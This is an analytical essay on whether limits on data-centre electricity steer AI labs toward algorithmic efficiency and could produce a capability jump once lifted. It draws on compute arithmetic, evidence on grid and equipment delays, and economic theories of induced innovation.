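# Does an energy ceiling push AI labs toward algorithmic efficiency, and would lifting it cause a sudden jump in capability?

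## What an energy ceiling is and how it could lead to a jump

Training an advanced AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, which run on specialised chips in large data centres and use a great deal of electricity. If an AI lab (a company that builds such models) cannot get more electricity, it has a reason to look for more efficient methods, which reach the same ability with fewer calculations. Some people fear that these methods would accumulate during the shortage, and that once power became plentiful again, labs would apply all of them on much larger machines. AI systems might then gain in months abilities that would otherwise have taken years.

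An energy ceiling is a limit on the electrical power available to AI data centres. It can come from a grid with no spare connections, a shortage of equipment such as turbines and transformers, or a law. A legislature can repeal a legal cap in a day, but new plants and power lines arrive one at a time over years, so a physical limit would end more gradually and be less likely to cause a sudden jump in capability.

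The fear rests on four links, all of which have to hold:

1. The ceiling binds: labs would use more power if they could get it, so the limit changes what they do.
2. Effort moves to efficiency: labs put more people, money and computing into saving power than they would have done without the limit.
3. The effort pays off, even though the research itself has to run on scarce power.
4. The gains come out suddenly when the ceiling lifts, instead of reaching users bit by bit while it holds.

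Each of these conditions could fail. If a lab runs short of chips or cash first, a limit on electricity will not constrain it. The labs may also have little effort left to redirect, since they already work hard on efficiency. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, described experiments on algorithms as essential before a lab commits to a long and costly training run. Efficiency research may stall if the computing available for it stops growing. And a lab that finds a better method can use it in its next model even during a shortage, which leaves a smaller gain for when the ceiling lifts.

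### How electricity becomes training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training one model. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent models at the frontier of the field at around 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The amount follows from the electricity supply by multiplication:

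Training compute = power × time × share of power reaching the chips × operations per joule × utilisation

A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt (GW) for 100 days uses 8.64 × 10¹⁵ joules, because a watt is one joule per second and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that a gigawatt would serve about a million US homes.

More than half of that energy never reaches the AI chips. For sites that use NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, Epoch AI estimates that the other parts of each server multiply the power needed by 1.53, network equipment and other machines outside the servers by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses by 1.4. The combined factor is 2.44, so about 41% of the electricity reaches the chips.

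Operations per joule is a chip's speed divided by the power it draws. Each chip in NVIDIA's GB300 rack can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. (The advertised figure is twice as high because it applies only when the chip can skip many zeros.) The chip's power rating is 1,400 watts, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, so it can perform about 1.8 × 10¹² operations per joule.

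Utilisation is the fraction of this peak speed that a training run achieves in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, and EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the US Electric Power Research Institute wrote with Epoch AI, gives 30–40% as the usual range for large runs. At 35% the sum comes out as follows:

8.64 × 10¹⁵ × 0.41 × 1.8 × 10¹² × 0.35 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

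As of July 2026, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI estimates. The imaginary run is more than four times as large.

NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, is now going into full production. For a 100-megawatt site, NVIDIA specifies 40,000 chips that together perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations a second, or 1.6 × 10¹² operations for each joule entering the site, including overheads. At that rate, a gigawatt site running for 100 days at 35% utilisation would perform 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These are NVIDIA's own numbers for a site designed around its product, and an ordinary site would probably fall short of them. Using 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process, would raise the total to about 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP under the same specification, although EPRI cautions that lower precision can harm training or reduce utilisation.

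### Why compute keeps growing on a fixed supply

Replacing the GB300 chips in this example with Vera Rubin chips would roughly double the compute without using more power. Compute can therefore keep growing under a power ceiling as long as chips improve and labs can buy the new ones.

The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. EPRI describes that rate as the trend across only nine widely used chips since 2019, with a confidence interval of 30–60%. It also reports a slower rate of 26% a year for a wider set of about 47 chips in use between 2010 and 2023.

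Figures for whole data centres fit the faster rate better. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies about 1.4 times more compute per watt each year. OpenAI's power supply grew between nine and ten times, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that its computing capacity grew about 17 times, so compute per watt rose by about a third each year. The OpenAI figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Epoch AI works out the company's compute from its power and from the mix of chips that NVIDIA sold. They do show how quickly better chips spread through a real fleet when it is growing fast. Under an energy ceiling, better chips would spread only as the fleet's owner retired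 old ones.

The other terms in the formula have less room to improve. EPRI calculates that perfect cooling and power delivery would save large operators at most about 20% of their electricity, and that utilisation can rise by a factor of about 2.5, to 100%. Labs can also train for longer, but many runs already exceed 100 days, and a lab that trains for much longer risks finishing with outdated methods. Chip efficiency has more room. EPRI cites an estimate that current types of processor could become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient before they reach physical limits, though at recent rates of improvement even the low end of that range is ten to fifteen years away.

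Without a ceiling, more power has been the largest single source of growth in training compute. In EPRI's example, training compute grows 4 times a year, while runs get 1.26 times longer and chips get 1.4 times more efficient. More power has to supply the remaining factor of about 2.3 (4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4). With power fixed, compute grows 1.8 times a year if runs keep getting longer, or 1.4 times if they do not. The table compares growth from better chips alone with the trend in frontier training compute since 2018, which EPRI puts at 4.2 times a year.

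| Years under the ceiling | Chips improve 26% a year | Chips improve 40% a year | No ceiling, 4.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3× | 1.4× | 4.2× |
| 3 | 2.0× | 2.7× | 74× |
| 5 | 3.2× | 5.4× | about 1,300× |

Both sides of the comparison are optimistic. The middle columns assume that a lab replaces its whole fleet with the latest chips every year, which would be ruinously expensive. The last column extends a trend that EPRI expects cost alone to slow, almost certainly by the 2030s. Even so, a binding ceiling would leave labs far behind the path they have been on, which would give them a motive to look elsewhere for progress.

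### Training, experiments and effective compute

Labs divide their computing power between training models, testing research ideas (experiment compute) and running finished models for customers (inference). Epoch AI describes AI's power demand as split roughly equally among the three. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the run that produces the final model accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending, because experiments keep chips less busy.

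A lab under a ceiling can still change how it splits its power. It can enlarge its next training run by taking power from experiments or from serving customers. It can also shift power from training to efficiency research and accept smaller models for now.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a given capability needs. If a lab needs 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model that passes a certain hard exam, and two years later needs only 2 × 10²⁶, its algorithmic efficiency has risen fivefold. Better training data counts towards this as well as better algorithms. The rate of improvement is hard to measure. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold.

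Researchers combine the two sources of progress into effective compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency relative to the reference year and C is training compute. If the lab in the example still uses 10²⁷ FLOP after two years, its effective compute is 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, because the old methods would have needed that much to produce an equally good model. Better chips would also have about doubled C over those two years on the same electricity, which would bring effective compute to about 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times the starting level.

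The multiplication is a simplification because it assumes that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Some innovations are scale-dependent and save proportionally more in larger runs. Epoch AI also points out that the multiplication does not work for distillation, in which a lab trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Distillation lets a lab reproduce existing capabilities with much less compute, but not go beyond the best model it already has.

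### What could pile up while the ceiling holds

An overhang is capability that labs could gain quickly once a limit goes away, because other inputs improved while the limit held. Under an energy ceiling, those inputs could be chips, money and plans that labs lack the power to use, or better algorithms. Some would come into use faster than others.

Unused chips would have the fastest effect, since they add compute as soon as someone connects them. A small stock always exists, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters from NVIDIA's sale of a chip to its first use. A power shortage would increase this stock, though probably not without limit. With performance per watt improving 40% a year, a chip that has waited two years does about half as much per watt as a new one, and buyers who expect no new power have little reason to keep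 ordering.

Money and plans take longer to turn into compute. OpenAI's Stargate programme of data centres had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, and Epoch AI projects that it will exceed 9 GW by 2029. Much of that difference is construction in progress and would exist without any electricity shortage, but a lasting ceiling could leave a similar backlog of approved sites and committed capital. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, so clearing such a backlog would increase compute steeply over a year or two rather than overnight.

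The fear of a jump is mostly about better algorithms, but these are hard to save up because labs can use them as soon as they find them. The lab in the earlier example increased its effective compute tenfold during two years under the ceiling, with a fivefold gain from algorithms and a twofold gain from chips. If the ceiling lifts and the lab triples its power, its effective compute only triples, because the models it trained during the shortage already used the better algorithms. Tripling its power would not by itself put the lab ahead of where it would have been with no ceiling. Two years of growth at 4.2 times a year would have multiplied its training compute by about 18, compared with 6 here (twice from chips and three times from power). To come out ahead, the lab would need algorithms about three times better than it would have had without the shortage.

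The jump is larger if the lab's innovations work better at larger scale. Suppose its methods multiply effective compute by 5 on the old machine and by 8 on one three times as large. When the ceiling lifts, effective compute then rises 4.8 times, instead of the 3 times it would rise if the methods worked equally well on both machines. Some ideas may also be useful only at a scale that the ceiling rules out. Epoch AI gives two examples, training on human feedback and training models to reason at length. Both would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, from 2019, but became important at the scale of GPT-4, from 2023. Labs could pass over ideas like these while power was short, and discover their value only when they could try them on larger models.

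## How far power limits AI labs today

The heads of the big AI companies say they cannot get as much electricity as they want. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, and Jensen Huang, who runs NVIDIA, expects every future data centre to be "power-limited". These remarks are weak evidence because companies that want faster permits have a reason to make them. They also don't show whether electricity costs more than before, arrives years late however much a lab offers to pay, or is fixed in total, as it would be under a legal cap. In late 2026 most of the evidence is of delay, and most of it comes from the United States.

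### Capacity is growing fast, but behind plan

Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of power capacity in the last quarter of 2025, close to New York State's peak demand. The record power capacity for a single site doubles every ten months, which is growth of about 2.3 times a year. The power supply of the largest sites has therefore so far grown about as fast as EPRI's example of fourfold growth in training compute requires. Epoch AI also reports that the largest site by computing capacity had the equivalent of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025.

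Many data centre projects are running late. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports figures from Sightline Climate, a data firm, on capacity due to open worldwide in 2026. Early in the year, 5 GW was under construction, while up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction. A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so most of the 11 GW will probably be late. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had also slipped. Even so, a record of nearly 6 GW opened that year, and Sightline expected 2026 to beat it. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites a similar finding by Bloomberg for the United States, where only a third of the 12 GW of campuses planned for 2026 was under construction.

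Sightline's count probably misses much of the new capacity. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If chips become 1.4 times more efficient each year, the power new chips need grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year. At that rate, roughly 13 of the 30 GW would have arrived during 2025, twice what Sightline found.

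Forecasts differ even more widely. In *US Grid Constraints*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect US data centres to add 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW a year by 2030, and they consider many headlines about delays overblown. If annual additions grew by a constant percentage between those years, they would total about 236 GW over the five years. At half load, that capacity would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, compares more cautious forecasts for all US data centres in 2030, with 426 TWh from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and 383 to 793 TWh from EPRI. Anthropic has estimated that US AI alone will need at least 50 GW by 2028, or 438 TWh a year at full load.

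The gap between these numbers partly reflects doubt that customers will want so much AI, and partly doubt that anyone can deliver the power. Mytton warns that an announced data centre is only a claim on electricity, land and equipment. Developers announce more than they can build, so many projects can run late even during very fast growth, and the delays alone don't prove that power was the cause.

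### How long labs wait for power

The queues for grid connections are better evidence of how far power limits labs. Before a new power plant or data centre can connect, the grid operator must study how it would change power flows and whether the network needs upgrading. The median US power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Gillett, who argues that the country has enough energy but lacks a quick way to connect it. A data centre can wait as long as seven years, according to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, several times longer than it takes to build.

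Equipment deliveries are also slow. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the wait for gas turbines, and for the transformers that connect a power plant to the grid, at three to four years, up from about 18 months. Horton gives more than five years for large turbines and five or more for high-voltage transformers. Turbine manufacturers' backlogs support these estimates. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that GE Vernova is now taking reservations for 2031. Siemens has a backlog of nearly 70 GW and booked 15 GW of new orders in one quarter, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*.

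The US grid has little room left. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that it gains only about 15 GW a year of capacity that operators can count on at peak demand, and all customers have to share it. They expect spare capacity, after peak demand and the required reserve, to fall below zero by 2027. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, secured a reserve of only 14.4% in its capacity auction for 2027–28, about 6.5 GW short of its 20% target. Developers already face delays. For example, a utility may agree to supply 500 megawatts (MW) in 2027, then move the date to 2029 because it cannot get the equipment, and it often pays no penalty.

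Suppliers are responding to these delays. Patel (2026) reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* that the Italian manufacturer is returning to the United States while GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power expand production. Siemens plans to increase its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030. The power available at a given site is therefore fixed for perhaps three to five years, and much less fixed after that. Truly fixing the total would take a law, and the existing moratoria on data centres, such as New York's, each cover only one state.

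### Why price gives a weak push and rationing a strong one

Electricity is a small part of what a data centre costs. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will cost well over $40 billion and draw 1.2 GW at its peak, according to Gillett. Running flat out for a year, it would use 10.5 billion kilowatt-hours. Suppose that electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, roughly what US industrial customers pay, and that the owner spreads the $40 billion over five years:

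Electricity: 10.5 billion × $0.08 ≈ $0.84 billion a year

Campus: $40 billion ÷ 5 = $8 billion a year

Electricity's share: 0.84 ÷ 8.84 ≈ 9.5%

Doubling the price of electricity would therefore make compute about 9.5% more expensive. The true figure is probably lower, since the campus costs more than $40 billion and the calculation leaves out interest, staff and repairs. Spreading the cost of the buildings over a longer life than the chips would raise the figure slightly.

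An efficiency gain can be worth more to a lab that cannot get more power. Suppose a 1 GW site has the same costs, about $7.4 billion a year, and a new method does the same work with 10% less compute. If the lab can buy all the power it wants, the method saves it $0.74 billion a year. If it can't, the method frees a tenth of a gigawatt, which the lab can use to serve more customers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's revenue from selling access to its models is tens of billions of dollars a year for each gigawatt. At $20 billion per gigawatt, the freed capacity would bring in $2 billion a year.

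| The lab's situation | Yearly value of a 10% saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Unlimited power at 8 cents | $0.74 billion |
| Unlimited power at 16 cents | $0.81 billion |
| No more power at any price | about $2 billion |

Electricity would have to cost about $1.50 a kilowatt-hour, nineteen times the starting price, for price alone to push labs toward efficiency as strongly as rationing does in this example. The assumed $20 billion in revenue is generous, because it is an average and new customers would probably pay less than existing ones. Power used for training brings in no revenue directly. But even at half that revenue, rationing would push labs harder than a doubling of the electricity price.

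While it lasts, a delay in getting power pushes a lab toward efficiency as strongly as a fixed cap on power does, but it favors shorter research projects. A lab that expects its power connection in two years gains little from a project that takes three years to produce savings, so it will look for quicker ones. Under a cap with no end date, the longer project is worth starting too.

### Can labs buy their way out?

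The same arithmetic explains why labs will pay a great deal to avoid waiting. In December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued that power was less of a bottleneck in America than people thought. Nearly a year later, purchases by labs and their suppliers are the strongest evidence for that view.

When a grid connection is delayed, a data centre can generate its own electricity "behind the meter", meaning on its own side of the utility's meter. This was rare until recently. SemiAnalysis noted in an earlier study that every major AI cluster except Elon Musk's ran on grid power. By September 2026, suppliers of on-site generation had 75 GW of binding orders, according to Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*. Buyers have avoided the queue for large turbines by using fuel cells and engines from firms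 such as Wärtsilä and Bergen. Holbrook and colleagues write that this proved far easier than many had feared, and they expect on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centres from 2028. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts to this industry and was early to bet on on-site gas, so it has some stake in being right. Binding orders are stronger evidence than forecasts, though, because the buyers have committed money.

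Horton, who worked on energy policy in the British government for eight years, uses a projection in which US AI data centres grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. At the same pace, they would reach 500 GW in 2035 and use more electricity than all American customers buy today. Any power network that large needs made-to-order high-voltage transformers, whether or not it connects to the public grid. Manufacturers are slow to expand their factories because they remember the last boom. US companies added more than 200 GW of power plants between 2000 and 2005, and then demand fell away. ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, closed factories and cut 10% of the jobs in its transformer business. Horton argues that unless AI companies start paying for energy infrastructure now, growth could slow in the 2030s even if no one chooses to slow it.

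The starting figure of 5 GW for the United States looks too low. If the whole world had 30 GW at the end of 2025, the United States almost certainly had more than 5 GW. An industry that is further along will reach the hard part of the expansion sooner, but it has also already found more power than the older projection allowed for.

Horton's point about scale is stronger. Going from 50 to 500 GW in five years means adding 90 GW a year. The backlogs of GE Vernova and Siemens, which include orders from customers of every kind, total about 186 GW, or roughly two years of that growth. Today's waits are weaker evidence about the 2030s. A five-year wait for a transformer is a serious obstacle to a data centre planned for 2029, but a small one to a data centre planned for 2035 if someone orders in time. AI companies could also pay manufacturers in advance so that the manufacturers don't bear the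 risk of overcapacity. Developers already do something similar for utilities. In 2026, for example, the data centre company Switch arranged a multi-billion-dollar letter of credit to back its commitments to power suppliers.

Ho and colleagues can therefore be right about the next few years and Horton about the 2030s. They disagree about whether money can increase supply fast enough, and orders placed in the next two or three years will do much to settle that question.

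Epoch AI has predicted that longer lead times, not only for power, will slow the growth of AI compute. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it. Renting chips takes almost no time, buying them takes about half a year, and building a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years. Investors want to see a return on one expansion before they pay for the next, so longer lead times mean slower growth. On the mid-2025 trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, and longer lead times would delay that to around 2035. Epoch AI says the effect could be much smaller, perhaps four months for each tenfold increase. But its estimate for power plants now looks optimistic, because Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give at least four years for a grid-connected gas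 plant.

### Ways around a local shortage

On-site gas is the main workaround because it is quick. Developers are asking for delivery in 2027–28, but the grid might not connect them until 2030. On-site gas has also become cheaper because labs now accept more interruptions. Data centres used to aim for 99.999% availability, which takes a lot of spare equipment. Many of Meta's newer AI sites aim for 99%, which allows up to three and a half days a year without power, and have no backup generators. These generators cost about $1 million per MW, so leaving them out saves about $1 billion on a gigawatt site.

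How much of this will get built is uncertain. Cleanview found 46 data centres, totalling 56 GW, that plan to generate their own power, and Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas plants of this kind. The 75 GW of firm orders is less than half of that. Horton reports that portable turbines are taking longer to get as more data centres want them, and that neighbours object to the noise and pollution.

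Solar panels with batteries are quick to manufacture and need no turbine. Jigar Shah, who ran the US Energy Department's loan office under President Biden, says in Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current ‘race’ for power* that they are the only way to meet the growth in demand. Horton accepts that solar and batteries could run a 100 MW data centre but thinks that a gigawatt site would still have to wait for high-voltage transformers. That objection applies equally to on-site gas, yet developers are planning gas-powered sites of 5 GW and more in Texas. If those open on time, transformers can't be the barrier that Horton describes. Developers prefer gas for now. Better Data Center Project estimates that renewables will provide less than 20% of the energy in current proposals for on-site power by 2032.

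A data centre can also connect sooner if it agrees to use less power when demand peaks. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cites a Duke University estimate that US grids could take on roughly 100 GW of new data centres this way without new plants or lines. This is consistent with the forecast that spare capacity will run out by 2027, because grid operators measure spare capacity at the peak, and the grid has plenty for most of the year. Training runs suit this arrangement because a lab can pause them for a few hours, which is harder to do with a service that customers are using.

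Spreading one training run over many sites gets around a local power shortage. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, averaging less than 1 GW each. By the formula in the previous section, such a run would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days with GB300 chips, before any loss from exchanging data between sites. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first, so spreading a run across distant sites is more of a fallback. It would not help with a national shortage or a cap on total power.

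Building data centres abroad would ease a national power limit. China connected 429 GW of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst quoted by the Delaware Valley Journal. But US labs can use little of that capacity, and Chinese labs are short of chips rather than power. The Gulf states have energy and money, but Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

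### Are chips or money the tighter limit?

If a gigawatt earns a lab $20 billion a year and costs $7.4 billion, before staff and research, the lab should want many more gigawatts. Many people in the field think a shortage of power is what stops it from having them already. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity, though it assumes this rather than trying to prove it. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) describes an IEA study from November in similar terms, saying that supply is barely keeping up and that the grid, not chips, is the bottleneck.

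Unsold chips don't seem to be piling up, which we would expect if power were much scarcer than chips. Amazon told investors in early 2026 that its Trainium2 chip was largely sold out and that the newer Trainium3, which had only just started shipping, was nearly fully subscribed. Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes for Google doubled in total computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Buyers may be stockpiling some of these chips, but few would buy so many unless they expected to have the power to run them.

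Chips and power probably limit AI labs about equally, because labs plan them together. A lab that expects a new site in 2028 orders its chips for 2028, and a chipmaker that expects its customers to be short of power has less reason to build factories. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell the two limits apart. It also means a sudden abundance of electricity would not quickly make compute abundant. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years and a new one four to five, which is as long as the wait for a turbine.

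Money has been easier to find. In August 2026 Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But in June it had projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep spending at that pace. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. Two more years of that growth would take it to $640 billion a year, not far short of the $800 billion that Horton says the whole industry spends on data centres today. At that pace, money would probably become the tighter limit by about 2028, before the equipment shortage that Horton expects in the 2030s.

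## When scarcity of an input directs invention toward saving it

Economists have argued for almost a century about whether a shortage of an input leads people to invent ways to use less of it. The argument began with labour. In *The Theory of Wages*, John Hicks (1932) tried to explain why most inventions seemed to save labour rather than capital such as machines and buildings. Capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, which made workers relatively expensive. Hicks suggested that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", particularly to inventions that use less of whatever has become more expensive.

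Invention is only one response to a scarce input. When the input becomes more expensive, customers can buy fewer of the goods that require it, and firms can adopt known methods that were not profitable before. An AI lab short of power could likewise limit a product that uses a lot of computing, such as video generation, train with lower-precision numbers, or look for better algorithms. Only the search for better algorithms could build up a stock of new methods for later.

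Labs may drop even new methods once the shortage ends. Hicks distinguished inventions that are profitable only at the new prices from those that would have been profitable at the old prices too, if anyone had thought of them. Suppose a method cuts the compute for a training run by 20% but takes engineers six extra months to set up. A lab that can't get more power might accept the delay. Once power was plentiful, the lab would drop the method and buy more chips, so the method would add nothing to a jump in capability. The lab would keep using a method that saved 20% with no drawbacks.

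Hicks thought that inventions of this lasting kind were uncommon and most likely to occur in industries that had long kept to old methods. AI is not such an industry. But Hicks was reasoning from general principles rather than counting inventions, and researchers in a field as young as AI have probably overlooked a good deal.

### Do firms care which cost they cut?

By the 1960s many economists had rejected Hicks's idea. One of them, W. E. G. Salter, objected that an entrepreneur wants to reduce total costs and doesn't mind which cost falls (quoted in Rosenberg 1969, *The Direction of Technological Change*). Even after wages rise, an invention that saves $1 million of machinery is as welcome as one that saves $1 million of wages.

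Salter was right that a dollar saved on one input is worth the same as a dollar saved on another, but a rise in an input's price increases the savings from using less of it. Suppose a lab spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on everything else. It could save $6 million by finding a method that cuts its use of compute by 10%, or one that cuts its other costs by 15%. If the price of compute doubles and the lab uses the same amount, the first method saves $12 million and the second still saves $6 million. The lab then has a reason to favor looking for savings in compute, unless they are much harder to find.

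William Fellner, another critic whom Rosenberg quotes, limited the objection to cases where firms compete freely for inputs, "with no factor rationing to individual firms". A binding energy ceiling breaks that condition. A lab that cannot buy another megawatt at any price can't turn money saved on salaries into more power, so it cares which input it saves.

Rosenberg's own answer to the critics is that firms always want to cut costs of every kind but can't search everywhere at once, so something has to draw their attention to one problem. In nineteenth-century England, a strike often did this. When the skilled cotton spinners of Manchester stopped work in 1825, their employers went to the engineer Richard Roberts, who invented a spinning machine that could replace them. A strike of boilermakers led William Fairbairn to develop a riveting machine, patented in 1837. With it, two men and a boy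 could fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy used to fix in a twelve-hour day.

Official restrictions have had similar effects. In the 1840s the British Admiralty limited the shape and size of a railway bridge over the Menai Strait in Wales so that ships could pass. The engineers had to design a new kind of iron bridge, and what they learned about the strength of iron soon helped people build cranes, ships and tall buildings. Rosenberg argues that the size of a discovery need not be systematically related to the size of the problem that prompted the search. If the same is true of AI, a mild power shortage could lead to a large gain in efficiency, and a severe one to very little.

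These stories are weak evidence of how often scarcity leads to invention. Rosenberg was looking for cases in which a constraint led to an invention, and so would have left out shortages that simply made everyone poorer. Rosenberg admits that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, and claims only that "new constraints have sometimes proven beneficial".

Attention to a shortage can also lead people to find another source instead of using less. Rosenberg notes that many nineteenth-century mill owners turned to steam because the rivers that drove their waterwheels were unreliable. AI developers have done much the same by ordering 75 GW of on-site generation. As long as they can do this, some of the inventive effort that a power shortage prompts will go into fuel cells and gas engines rather than algorithms.

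### The price effect and the market-size effect

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the older debate more rigorous by asking how inventors make money. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes an economy in which inventors can improve the technologies that work with one input or those that work with another, and choose whichever is more profitable. When an input becomes scarce, the profit from improving the technologies that use it changes in two ways.

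Goods made with a scarce input become more expensive, so a technology that helps make them earns more. This price effect encourages inventors to work on the scarce input. But there is also less of the input for the technology to work with, so inventors have fewer customers. For example, a better welding tool sells poorly in a country with few welders, even if they are well paid. This market-size effect pushes inventors toward abundant inputs.

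Whether the price effect or the market-size effect is larger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how far firms change the mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. At σ = 0.5, a 10% rise in the relative price of an input cuts its use, relative to the other input, by about 5%. When inputs are this hard to swap, a shortage of one raises its price steeply, so the price effect is larger. The market-size effect is larger when inputs are easy to swap, because firms turn to the other input and the scarce one's price hardly changes.

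In the simplest version of the model, the outcome is a single formula:

Relative technology ∝ (relative supply)^(σ − 1)

Relative technology means how advanced the technologies for the scarce input are compared with those for the other input. Suppose the supply of one input halves. The market for its technologies also halves, but higher prices multiply inventors' profits by 2^(1/σ). At σ = 0.5, that is a factor of four, so the profit from working on the scarce input doubles overall. Inventors switch to that input, and each improvement makes it less scarce in practice and brings the profit back down. They stop switching once relative technology has risen by a factor of 0.5^(0.5 − 1), or about 1.4.

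| σ | Price effect on profit | Market-size effect on profit | Both together | Relative technology in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4× | 0.5× | 2× | 1.4× |
| 1 | 2× | 0.5× | 1× | 1× |
| 1.5 | 1.6× | 0.5× | 0.8× | 0.7× |

At σ = 1.5, the same shortage leaves the technologies for the scarce input about 30% less advanced, relative to the others, than they would have been. Hicks's prediction therefore holds in this model only when σ is below 1. Even then, the formula gives only the ratio between the two kinds of technology. That ratio could rise by a factor of 1.4 because inventors did more for the scarce input or because they did less for the other one, and only the first would help a lab reach higher capability.

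Acemoglu writes in his lecture slides *Directed Technological Change* (2016) that the market-size effect will often be stronger than the price effect. Energy may be an exception, because Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson estimate that other inputs can hardly replace it in the short run.

For an AI lab, the answer depends on which two inputs we compare. Chips and electricity are almost impossible to substitute for each other, because a chip without power does nothing. With σ close to zero, halving the power supply would roughly double relative power-saving technology, so an energy ceiling should push chipmakers hard toward more operations per joule. A better algorithm saves chips and electricity together, so the relevant σ is between compute and the other inputs to a model, chiefly researchers and data. Nobody has a good estimate of that σ. The theory therefore gives a clearer reason to expect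 a power shortage to improve chips than to expect it to improve algorithms.

### When scarcity discourages invention

Inventors can focus on saving a scarce input and still invent less in total. Acemoglu (2010) examines the effect of scarcity on total invention in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, starting with economic history. H. J. Habakkuk had argued in 1962 that American industry mechanised faster than British industry because American workers were scarce. Robert Allen made a similar argument about the Industrial Revolution. High British wages made the spinning jenny worth buying, while it spread much more slowly in France and India, where labour was cheaper. Mark Elvin suggested that producers in China gave up a sophisticated fourteenth-century spinning wheel largely because labour was cheap. A lab might likewise give up a power-saving method once power was plentiful.

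Acemoglu shows that these accounts hold only if better technology reduces the value of one more unit of the scarce input. A machine that does the work of weavers makes an extra weaver less useful, so a shortage of weavers encourages people to develop it. But a faster hand loom makes each weaver more productive, so a shortage of weavers slows invention by reducing the gain from improving the loom.

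In many standard economic models, as with the hand loom, scarcity of an input weakens the incentive to improve the technology that uses it. Suppose that a firm's output is A × C, where A is the quality of its technology and C is the quantity of some input. With 100 units of the input, raising A from 1 to 1.1 adds 10 units of output. With 50 units, the same improvement adds only 5, so halving the input halves the reward for improving the technology. Scarcity also reduces this reward in any Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is a product of inputs raised to fixed powers.

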